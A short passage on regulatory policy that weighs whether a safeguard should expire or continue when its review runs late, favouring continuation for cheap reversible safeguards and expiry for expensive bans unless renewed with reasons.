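The regulator also has to decide what happens if a review runs late. Stalling the review benefits a safeguard's opponents if the safeguard expires automatically, and its supporters if it continues. Comparing the costs favours letting cheap, reversible safeguards continue until the review is complete. Expensive bans should expire unless the government renews them and gives its reasons, but this is a judgement about who should bear the burden of delay, and no experiment has compared the two defaults.
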